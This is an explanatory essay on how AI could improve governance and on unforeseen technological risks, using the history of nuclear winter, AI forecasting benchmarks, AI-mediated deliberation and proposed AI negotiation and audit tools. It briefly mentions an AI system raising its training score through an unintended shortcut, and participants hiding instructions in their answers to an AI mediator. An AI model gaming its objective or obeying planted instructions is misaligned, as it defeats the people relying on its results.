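# How AI May Improve Governance, and Why Unforeseen Technological Risks Are Hard to Plan For

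## What are unknown unknowns, and why do they matter to the use of AI in governance?

An unknown unknown is a possibility missing from a planner's list, so nobody has given it a probability or prepared a response to it. Governance is the institutions, rules and procedures that states, firms and international bodies use to make and enforce collective decisions. Unknown unknowns matter to it because much of modern governance starts from a list of dangers. Governments and other bodies can use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast, deliberate and administer, which may help them cope better with surprises. But AI is also a new technology, and new technologies have often surprised the people who build them.

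### The example of nuclear winter

The United States exploded the first nuclear device in July 1945. The National Academies, in *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects* (1985), traced what scientists learned about such weapons over the next four decades. Strategists argued into the early 1960s over whether blast or fire was the main means of destruction, and settled on blast because every explosion was certain to produce it. Two American projects, Gabriel and Sunshine, studied radioactive fallout between 1949 and 1959. In the mid-1960s analysts studied the dust that ground-level explosions would throw up. In 1973 two scientists pointed out that nuclear fireballs would carry nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone. In 1975 the US National Research Council reported that a large war might remove about half of the world's ozone, and that the dust from 10,000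 megatons of explosions would probably cool the climate no more than the 1883 eruption of Krakatau did.

None of these assessments accounted for smoke. Everyone in the field knew that nuclear weapons start fires, but they considered only the harm fire does to people and buildings near the target. In early 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks circulated a draft paper with the first quantitative evidence that smoke from those fires could block sunlight on a large scale. They left open whether the ground below would warm or cool. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan took up the idea and in 1983 published the calculations that gave "nuclear winter" its name.

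The mechanism is simple once someone has pointed it out. In *Nuclear winter* (1985), Levi and Rothman explained to physicists that soot strongly absorbs incoming sunlight but lets through most of the infrared radiation by which the Earth sheds heat. The ground therefore loses its source of warmth and keeps cooling, the reverse of a greenhouse effect. Dust mostly scatters light, and much of the scattered light still reaches the surface. Turco's group modelled a 5,000-megaton war and found that temperatures over land would fall by about 30 °C within 20 days. Their crude model treated the atmosphere as one averaged column of air and left out the oceans, which the group thought would make the fall about 30% smaller in mid-continent and 70% smaller near coasts. With dust and no smoke, the same model gave an average drop of about 3 °C over the first year. Earlier studies had examined dust but missed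 the larger effect of smoke.

Nobody had planned the discovery. Crutzen and Birks wrote their paper for a study that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences had launched. Separately, Luis Alvarez and colleagues inferred from a thin layer of clay in 1980 that an asteroid had raised a global dust cloud and killed off the dinosaurs. Their work prompted an American panel to look again at nuclear dust. Members of Turco's group had studied volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms. The National Academies credited the whole reassessment to "a series of unplanned, separate scientific developments", and wondered whether anyone even then understood the full range of consequences.

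Nuclear winter, once an unforeseen danger, is now a recognised one, but nobody can yet say how severe it would be. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report requested by the US Congress, found large uncertainties at every step from the explosions to their effects on society, including how many warheads a war would involve, what would burn in a modern city, how high the soot would rise, and how quickly rain would wash it out. These uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reported that scientists remain divided over the climatic effects.

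### Risk, uncertainty and the missing item

In everyday speech, "risk" means any danger. The American economist Frank Knight used the word more narrowly in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), to mean uncertainty that somebody can measure, as with dice or fire insurance. Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where no one can measure the probabilities.

An urn like those economists use can illustrate the difference. Suppose it holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or black in an undisclosed proportion. The chance of drawing a red ball is one in three, which is risk in Knight's sense. The chance of drawing a yellow ball is unknown but lies between zero and two in three, which is Knightian uncertainty. Now suppose the urn also contains a wasp. The person about to reach in has assigned no probability to this because they haven't considered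 it, so the wasp is an unknown unknown. Some economists extend Knight's term to cover the wasp, but the narrower sense is more useful because someone unsure about yellow balls can at least prepare for one.

A known unknown is a possibility that the planner has listed but does not understand well or cannot quantify. Yellow balls are a known unknown, as is nuclear winter today, while the wasp is an unknown unknown.

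Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked him about the lack of evidence that Iraq's government had supplied terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. Engineers had used the terms for decades, though many listeners took his answer for wordplay. Lieutenant General William Bunker observed in 1968 that developers of complex weapons meet both kinds of unknown. By 1969 the American defence industry had shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks", and the term was common at NASA. The consulting engineer E. D'Appolonia gave what may be the clearest early definition in 1979, in evidence to an inquiry into uranium mining in British Columbia. On this account, known unknowns are conditions that an engineer can reasonably anticipate but cannot quantify from past experience. Unknown unknowns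 potentially pose the greater risk, because past experience and investigation give no reason to expect them.

Terms like "unknown unknowns" describe both whether a planner is aware of a danger and whether the planner understands it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses these two distinctions to sort dangers into four categories, and gives an AI example of each. Each category also has a parallel in the history of nuclear weapons.

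| | The planner is aware of the danger | The planner is not aware of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is understood** | **Known known.** Nuclear: blast damage around an explosion. AI: a system that raises its training score by an unintended shortcut which testers can reproduce. | **Unknown known.** Nuclear: the dimming of sunlight by smoke, familiar from forest fires but absent from war studies. AI: unusual cases that theory covers and existing tests leave out. |
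| **The danger is not understood** | **Known unknown.** Nuclear: the depth of cooling after a war, since 1983. AI: sudden gains in ability that analysts expect without knowing what form they will take. | **Unknown unknown.** Nuclear: the climatic effect of wartime smoke, for a planner in 1960. AI: failures that arise from a combination of factors which no data yet suggest. |

No one can put a specific present-day example in the bottom right cell, because anyone who can write it down is already aware of it, so the example belongs further left. The cell can only contain past surprises or descriptions as general as the one Wisakanto and colleagues give.

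### Unknown to whom?

Smoke appears in both of the right-hand cells deliberately. In 1950 the smoke from a forest fire in western Canada spread across the continent and, by one estimate, lowered the day's highest temperature in Washington by several degrees Celsius. Weather forecasters therefore already knew the main fact, that smoke could cool places far from a fire. Levi and Rothman add that some studies of nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s loosely mentioned the possibility that smoke might severely affect the climate. In "Torch", a story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in April 1957, a warhead sets an oil field alight and the soot brings Arctic cold to much of North America and the Soviet Union. But nobody calculated how much smoke a nuclear war might produce, or how much sunlight it would block, until 1982. The calculation drew on widely different fields, and it took people from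 several of them to make it.

"Unknown" therefore means "unknown to somebody". A specialist may know a hazard well while a ministry's plans omit it, and the ministry will then budget and drill for it no more than if nobody knew about it. The ministry needs to hear from the right specialist, but a danger that no one has recognised must first be discovered.

For planning purposes, a hazard is known only when the people responsible for it have information about it that they can check and act on. By that standard, smoke was unknown to war planners before 1982. A magazine story had described the cold, but its author had no way to tell whether it would last an afternoon or a year. Science fiction has also described many dangers that do not exist, so a story is not an assessment.

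Planners can also know that their list of risks is incomplete without knowing what is missing. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975), described the growth of knowledge about these weapons as "a series of surprises". The Castle Bravo test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons when its designers expected about 8, and its fallout reached islanders 100 miles downwind. A 1962 explosion high above the Pacific created a belt of charged particles that damaged satellites. Other high-altitude tests blacked out radio for hours over hundreds of miles, and electromagnetic pulses turned out to disable electrical equipment, including some that controlled the weapons. The agency judged it likely, given this record, that other global processes, as yet unidentified, could threaten people far from any war, and in 1982 Crutzen and Birks described one.

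The forecast was sound but of little use to planners in 1975, because it gave no indication that smoke was a danger. The same agency also dismissed as far-fetched the earlier fear that accumulated fallout would extinguish all life, a reminder that some dangers can enter public discussion on thin evidence while others go undiscussed.

### Dangers already possible and dangers still to come

Long-term technological risk is the chance that technologies, including ones not yet invented, will cause serious harm over decades. The unknown risks fall into two kinds.

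Some dangers are already possible but nobody has recognised them. Nuclear winter was one such danger for perhaps two decades. The few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have darkened the sky over a hemisphere, but by the mid-1960s, according to Levi and Rothman, arsenals had grown large enough for a massive exchange. Governments did not know until 1982 that they could alter the climate in this way.

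Other dangers will become possible only when somebody invents the technology behind them. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines the scientific establishment of 1930 listing the threats to humanity's survival over the next hundred years. The list would have left out nuclear weapons, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938, and engineered pandemics, because genetic engineering dates from the 1960s.

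More thinking helps mainly with dangers that are already possible, because the evidence for them exists, even if it is scattered. By 1965, forests had burned, forecasters had watched the smoke travel, and physicists knew how soot absorbs light, so a determined group could have made at least a rough version of the 1982 calculation. Ord's 1930 panel was in a worse position because it lacked the physics, which another year of meetings would not have supplied.

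The difference between dangers that are already possible and those that depend on future technology is one of degree. People can sometimes foresee the dangers of a machine before they can build it, and scientists were seriously discussing the risks of artificial intelligence in the 1950s. Dangers that are already possible can also be hard to find. Scientists recognized the threat of nuclear winter only after research on a clay layer and Martian dust storms brought the right people together. Still, the difference affects how a government should prepare. Research and wider consultation can uncover present dangers, but a government has to rely more on its ability to react to future ones. It cannot easily tell how much of that ability it needs, although some writers have estimated the probability of an unforeseen catastrophe.

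### Two claims about AI

Much current regulation, including AI regulation, follows what officials call a risk-based approach. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin to describe how it usually works. A regulator decides who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, assesses the risk, assigns it to a category, and links each category to an institution with money and staff. European meat inspectors use this approach when they test for particular bacteria such as *Salmonella*. The European Union's AI Act extends it to software. Providers of high-risk systems will have to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimate their likelihood, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

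Fry objects that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty rather than risk, because no one can calculate the probability or impact of a bad outcome. That objection applies even to dangers the regulator has thought of. The regulator misses an unknown unknown one step earlier, when listing possible dangers, and refining the later steps will not add it to the list.

Two claims about AI start from this gap. The first is that institutions that use AI to make better decisions will be safer even against dangers nobody has named. An institution that notices odd results early, puts specialists in touch with one another and can agree quickly on a response has an advantage whatever the surprise is. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have argued for a version of this claim that concerns decision-making in general. In the case of nuclear winter, software that could combine research from forestry,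 planetary science and weapons programs might have connected the relevant findings before 1982, though this is conjecture.

The second claim is that the same AI may create more dangers that no one has identified. Engineers can assess the risk of a power grid failing by mapping its generators, lines and breakers and combining their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern neural network can't be broken down into components in this way, and that an AI system may find ways to meet its objective that its designers did not anticipate. An agency that depends on such a system accepts the risk of these failures along with the benefits. AI may also speed up research in other fields. Some of the resulting inventions could be dangerous, and there would be less time to study each one before the next arrived.

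Both claims can be true. A government could handle each surprise better than before but also face more surprises, and its safety would then depend on which effect was larger.

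## How can AI improve governance, and what has been measured?

A forecast, a summary of public opinion or an audit improves governance only if it is accurate, reaches someone with the power to act, and leads that person to a better decision. Most research has measured only accuracy. The evidence is best for forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. AI has also helped groups find statements they can agree on and helped officials complete some kinds of paperwork faster. Tools that might help states make and keep agreements are mostly still designs.

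### Forecasting

Governments use statistical models to forecast things like tax receipts. But many of their questions don't fit a statistical model, because the evidence is a news report, a speech or a court ruling, and somebody has to judge what it implies. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read such evidence, and several companies now build forecasting systems out of them.

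*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model work separately on the same question. Each copy searches the news, chooses its next search based on what it has found, and ends with a probability and a written explanation. The answers differ, since one copy may miss an important article and another may use the wrong base rate (how often such things have happened before). Averaging the forecasts evens out many of these errors. Having another model read all the explanations and pick a final figure did worse than averaging, because that model gave outlying opinions too much weight. In the version that worked, a supervising model looks for disagreements among the copies and runs further searches to settle them before it combines the forecasts.

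Language models tend to give forecasts that are too close to 50%, and may give 60% when the evidence supports 85%. In the last step, the team corrects for this with Platt scaling, a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%. A formula that squared the odds, for example, would turn a forecast of 60% (odds of 3 to 2) into 69% (9 to 4), and one of 90% into about 99%.

Testers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will hold, which it does, and a 30% chance of an election upset, which does not happen. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is 0.065. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best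 expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by claiming 90%.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, the Bridgewater system scored 0.1076, where lower is better. The median forecast scored 0.1110 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.1451 among the general public. The difference between the system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. The team also collected 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the traders' estimate of its probability. The system scored 0.1258 on these questions, worse than the market's 0.1106. Combining the two forecasts gave a better score than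 the market alone, which suggests that the system's forecasts contained information missing from the market price.

Those results come from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened and the testers have to prevent it from finding the outcome. This is difficult because even a harmless search for analysis of Google's share price can return an article written after the supposed date of the forecast. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and concluded that their findings were still valid. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* treats backtests as inconclusive because of such leaks.

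Live tests avoid the problem because nobody yet knows the answers. On the live leaderboard of ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters has closed quickly. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. The institute then changed to the Brier Index, a rescaled version on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. On 20 April 2026 the best AI system scored 67.9 and the superforecasters 70.9, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the best of them from a company called Cassi,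 were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the institute uses those answers to estimate how they would compare on later questions. It acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although forecasters do better in teams that discuss and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute concedes the first point and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

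Market prices complicate the comparison further. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and entrants see a recent price along with the question. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied it. None, including the superforecasters, who also saw the price, did reliably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on the index when they saw the price. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely better than guessing.

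Few policy questions have a market price, so a ministry should give more weight to the lower figure than to the higher one. Good search may partly make up for the missing price. On a set of 76 market questions, the Bridgewater system scored 0.085 when it could search the news but not see the price, which was better than the 0.096 scored by the price alone. The set is small and the test was another backtest, but the result suggests that a system can forecast well without a market price.

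Every season, Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with a team of its own professional forecasters, so the human baseline stays current. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the head-to-head scores of a team of the best bots against the professionals. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
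|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is so small that it provides almost no evidence of which team was better. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, an AI system took first place in September 2026 and others came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and that the contest only tests forecasts up to four months ahead.

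The best systems are now roughly level with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and they are far cheaper. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week over it, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes it produced an estimate of 7%, with reasons that included the number of different cold viruses and the difficulty of getting people to use nasal sprays for a mild illness. Nobody will know for years whether that estimate was good. At a few dollars per forecast, officials can get probabilities for the many middling decisions that would never justify hiring a panel.

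*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a good score does not guarantee that a decision-maker can use the probabilities as they stand. Suppose a health ministry can spend £5 million on preparing for an outbreak that would otherwise cost £100 million, so preparation pays whenever the chance of an outbreak is above 5%. Its forecaster gives a 2% chance to events that happen 10% of the time. The forecaster's expected Brier score on these events is 0.0964, against 0.0900 for one who says 10%. That difference would be easy to miss on a leaderboard, but a ministry relying on the 2% forecast would skip a precaution whose expected benefit is twice its cost.

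Ministers also need to know what will happen *if* they adopt a policy, which forecasters call a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did markedly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, a bad economy may help an opposition party win an election and then persist after it. The forecast "if the opposition wins, the economy will probably be weak" would then be correct, although the opposition did nothing to weaken the economy. The institute is now testing whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.

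There is even less evidence about longer-range forecasts. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. New technology also seems especially hard to forecast. Both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. One miss listed by Astral Codex Ten was a 5% chance, given in summer 2026, that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year.

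Every test described so far scores answers to questions that somebody thought to ask. A forecaster in 1975 could have scored well by accurately estimating how much dust from a nuclear war would cool the climate, even if nobody had asked about smoke. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told The Straits Times in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now come up with their own questions about the future, but the tournaments do not grade that ability. Mantic has also worked for the British government, which shows that officials wanted its forecasts, but not that the forecasts improved their decisions.

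### Deliberation

Besides forecasting what will happen, governments have to find out what people want, or at least what they will accept. Two ways to do this are citizens' assemblies and public consultations, but both are slow. A skilled facilitator can lead only one discussion at a time, and if a consultation attracts 50,000 replies, somebody has to read them.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the best-known experiment with AI as a mediator and published it in *Science* in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group, usually about five people, wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many statements on behalf of the group. A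 second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counted those predicted rankings as votes to choose which draft to show the group. The members then wrote criticisms, and the system repeated the process to produce a revised statement.

The experiments involved 5,734 people, including a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the British population in its main demographic features. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements included points from dissenting members' criticisms, not just the majority view.

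These are measured gains, although 56% is a modest margin and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professional facilitators. The system is named after Habermas, who held that a decision earns its legitimacy when people give one another reasons and answer them. But members of these groups wrote to a machine and never spoke to each other, so they missed the chance to question someone they disagreed with or to see that person as reasonable. Agreement is useful before a decision, but it is not evidence that the decision is right. The system did not check facts, as its makers acknowledged, so a group could converge on a statement that was clear, popular and false.

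Since then public bodies have mostly used AI for the simpler job of sorting opinions. In early 2025 officials in Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents of Bowling Green and the surrounding area what they wanted the place to be like in 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people used an online platform, Polis, to suggest about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on each other's ideas. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, grouped the ideas by topic and summarised where people agreed. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. In Britain, the government used a tool called Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government says the software sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result.

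Both exercises let officials take in more opinions than they could have read unaided. But participants chose to take part, so high agreement among them may not reflect the views of people who stayed away. The British virtual assembly avoided this problem by how it chose its members. The figures don't show that either exercise led to a better plan. An idea that 80% of voters like may also be one that requires no one to give anything up, and county planners mainly need help with ideas that do require sacrifices.

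A more ambitious version would interview people instead of only reading what they send in. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, proposes such a system for groups of 3 to 300 people. It would talk privately with each person, map where they disagree, and identify whose further input would be most likely to change that map. It would then propose next steps and revise them until most people found them acceptable. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible and cites the Habermas Machine as an early version. One worry is that participants might get their way by lying to the system or hiding instructions in their answers.

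### Administration and oversight

Most government work consists of tasks such as processing claims, drafting letters and summarising reports, rather than forecasting or deliberation. Officials already use AI assistants for these tasks on a large scale. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, the UK's Government Digital Service (2025) gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for the last three months of 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, roughly 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day.

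That figure is an average of people's own estimates, and the trial couldn't measure how they used the time. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences over the same months. Its evaluators set staff specific tasks and compared those who had the assistant with those who didn't. People with the assistant summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They made presentations about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They took longer to analyse data in a spreadsheet and got less accurate results. Most users were still satisfied with the assistant, but the department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

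The two studies are compatible. An official can save half an hour on drafting and lose some of it correcting slides, and the public benefits only if the time saved leads to shorter queues or fairer rulings. Neither study measured those outcomes. Both tested software from late 2024, and newer models may well do better with spreadsheets, so the results are more useful for designing future trials than for judging what assistants can do now. Some retrospective evidence also suggests that AI could improve a policy itself. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) cites research showing that a simple algorithm could have made a tax rebate programme more effective. Such a calculation leaves out whatever would have gone wrong in running the scheme, and public agencies have had some serious failures with algorithms.

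AI could also help the people who oversee officials. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American government has been in a trap since 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railways. An agency has to become complicated to govern a complicated technology, and then the courts, Congress and the public can no longer follow its work. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted as much while the Supreme Court was considering a technical case about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges who can't assess the substance of a decision check whether the agency followed the proper procedure, and the procedures have accumulated over the decades. Revising one number in the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

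Caputo proposes that overseers use AI to examine the decisions themselves. A system would read the agency's full record, put the technical parts into plain language, and identify the assumptions the conclusion depends on. A judge reviewing the air-pollution standard could then ask which assumption about health effects would change the limit if it were wrong, and make the agency defend it. At present, a judge might never find that assumption in a record thousands of pages long.

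American federal agencies also use AI. Their 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them in the category the government calls "high-impact". Caputo therefore proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would have to keep a dossier on each AI system that plays a part in a decision, recording its purpose, test results and successive versions. An update that in effect changed the rule a system applies would require the same public process as changing the rule itself. Courts, which in the past deferred to agencies' expertise, would instead defer to an agency when it had properly audited its AI systems.

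Caputo believes that current software could support this arrangement, provided that each field tests it first. The arrangement is still a proposal, and while it reduces the difficulty, it also shifts some of it to checking the AI system. A judge who relies on a summary needs a way to know what it left out, and may be no better able to assess an audit of the system than the science of air pollution. Caputo responds that one audit can serve for many decisions, so the work of checking need not grow with the volume of government business.

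Forethought goes further and imagines software with continuous access to an institution's internal records. The software would compare them with the institution's public statements and flag contradictions to an oversight body, without any human seeing the full set of records. Its example is the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of people for nonexistent losses reported by its faulty accounting software, Horizon. Inspectors could use the simplest version without new powers, on documents they can already demand. This is still only a design, but developers could measure how well it works by testing it on old scandals whose internal papers are now public, such as the emails of the energy company Enron. It would be harder to deal with an institution that knows about the software and falsifies the records it hands over.

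### Agreements

Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues at Forethought have compiled the fullest catalogue of tools for helping groups act together. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sorts AI applications partly by the kind of failure they would address. "Epistemic" tools, such as forecasting and automated fact-checking, would help people see what is coming. "Coordination" tools would help people who already see a problem well enough to act on it together. All the tools in this part of the catalogue are proposals.

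Negotiators often hide what they want, which can prevent agreement. Suppose a city wants to buy a plot of land. The owner would accept anything above £4 million, and the city would pay up to £6 million. If the owner insists on £5.8 million and the city claims it can't go beyond £4.5 million, the talks fail, although any price between £4 million and £6 million would have suited both. Forethought's design gives each side an AI delegate, which questions its client until it can identify what the client cares about. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral mediating system that can receive confidential information without passing it on. If both sides give the mediator their true limits and it proposes the midpoint, they settle at £5 million.

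An owner can still gain by bluffing to the mediator: if he expects the city to be honest, he can claim a limit of £5.5 million and get £5.75 million. Economic theory shows that no mediator can eliminate this incentive without giving up many worthwhile deals. Forethought hopes only to make lying less profitable, or to make it harder to tell when lying would help. An AI mediator's clearer advantage is that it could search through thousands of packages in a negotiation with thirty parties and a hundred clauses, which human diplomats have no time to do. The security that serious negotiations would need does not exist yet, so Forethought suggests practising on decisions like where to set an office thermostat.

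Other agreements fail because nobody can check compliance. Two states might both be willing to limit a weapon if each could be sure the other had done so, but neither will let the other's inspectors into its laboratories, because they would learn far more than whether the limit was being kept. Forethought proposes an AI auditor that would answer a list of questions agreed by both sides. The auditor reads all of the inspected side's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and writes a report that answers the questions and states how confident it is that nobody misled it. Both sides get the report, and the auditor's operators delete the data.

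For this to work, the rival state has to believe that the auditor saw real files, not staged ones, and the inspected state has to believe that nothing leaked. More ambitious versions would let each side verify the auditor's hardware and code without trusting whoever runs it. Forethought rates this among the hardest items in its catalogue and would start with business uses, such as showing that a product was ethically sourced without naming the suppliers. It also suggests building systems that try to detect whether their environment is fake, and measuring how often they succeed. Even a perfect auditor would answer only the questions on the agreed list, so a treaty checked by one would cover only the dangers its drafters had thought of.

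Background networking, a design described by Forethought, is more relevant to dangers that nobody has listed. AI assistants would keep track of what their users know and need, search constantly for people who ought to meet, and introduce them. Such a system might have introduced forest-fire researchers to analysts of nuclear war well before 1982. Forethought thinks the technology is within reach but has found no good answer to the privacy problem. A system that records what everybody wants could be used for surveillance if its data are open, and sealing the data would make it useful to criminals.

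The same goes for confidential negotiation, which would help a cartel or a group planning a coup as much as it helps two governments. Forethought admits this but still thinks some versions are worth speeding up, partly because it expects companies to build such tools anyway, with less thought for the harm. That is a reason to build them carefully, but it doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the harms, which Forethought calls an open question.

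### Would better information change anything?

A sceptic can accept all the measurements above and still doubt that governance will improve much. On this view, governments usually fail because the people in charge gain from the failure or would lose votes by acting, and a more accurate forecast of the consequences won't change those incentives. Some keen supporters of AI forecasting partly agree. Astral Codex Ten concedes that getting politicians to take forecasts seriously is hard. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that producing accurate forecasts may be easier than working out how to use them.

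The Post Office affair supports the sceptic up to a point. Some employees of the Post Office and of Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, knew that the software had faults while the prosecutions continued, so more information inside the organisation might have changed nothing. But the courts that convicted the sub-postmasters did not know about the faults and had no interest in protecting the software. An oversight tool of the kind Forethought describes would have helped by passing what insiders knew to people with different incentives.

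Information can also change which actions seem to be in a decision-maker's interest. If smoke from a successful nuclear first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, the strike is worth less to the attacker than its planners supposed, even if they care about nobody else.

The most direct reply is that better inspection can make agreements worth keeping. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to slow down a dangerous programme. If both slow down, each gains 3. If both press on, each gains 1. If only one presses on, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by pressing on whatever the other does, so both press on and gain 1 instead of 3. They already fully understand the situation, so telling them more about it won't help. Suppose they then sign a treaty that imposes a penalty worth 2 on a state caught cheating. If inspectors catch cheats with probability *q*,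 a state that cheats on an honest partner can expect 4 − 2*q*. That is less than the 3 it gets by keeping its word whenever *q* is above one half. Better inspection that raised the chance of detection from 40% to 60% would therefore make honesty the better policy for both, without changing what either wants.

This answers the sceptic in cases where all sides would welcome an agreement if they could trust it, but it does not help where one side prefers things as they are. In the example, both states must first sign the treaty and admit the auditor, and somebody must impose the penalty. A government that profits from what an auditor would find can refuse to let the auditor in. Forethought expects businesses to adopt negotiation and arbitration tools quickly because they save money, and expects diplomacy to lag behind. Continuous scrutiny of public bodies would probably need new laws, which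 those bodies may resist.

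## Why can ordinary risk assessment not take in what nobody has thought of?

Risk assessors estimate how likely and how harmful each danger on a list is, so a danger missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however large it may be. Forecasters and treaty inspectors have a similar limit, because forecasters answer the questions they are given and inspectors check the clauses that negotiators wrote. Most risk assessors know about this problem, and some add a line for "everything else". The line is worth having, but they tend to underestimate the risk it covers, and nobody can use it to prepare for a specific danger.

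### Three questions and a sum

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the method its best-known form. Writing during a fierce argument over nuclear reactors, they reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? They defined risk as the table of answers, in which each row gives a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage.

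Many analysts then multiply the numbers in each row. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives the usual definition, in which an event's risk is its probability times its consequences, measured for example in euros per year. Adding up these products gives the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick thought multiplying was misleading, because a small chance of a huge loss can have the same product as a large chance of a small one. They preferred to draw a curve showing, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. But the curve, like the sum, can be calculated only from the rows in the table.

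Suppose an agency's risk register lists two hazards, and there is a third that nobody has thought of. At most one of the three occurs in any year.

| | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hazard A | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Named hazard B | 0.5% | 400 | 2 |
| **Total on the register** | **1.5%** | | **3** |
| Unlisted hazard C | 0.2% | 5,000 | 10 |
| **True total** | **1.7%** | | **13** |

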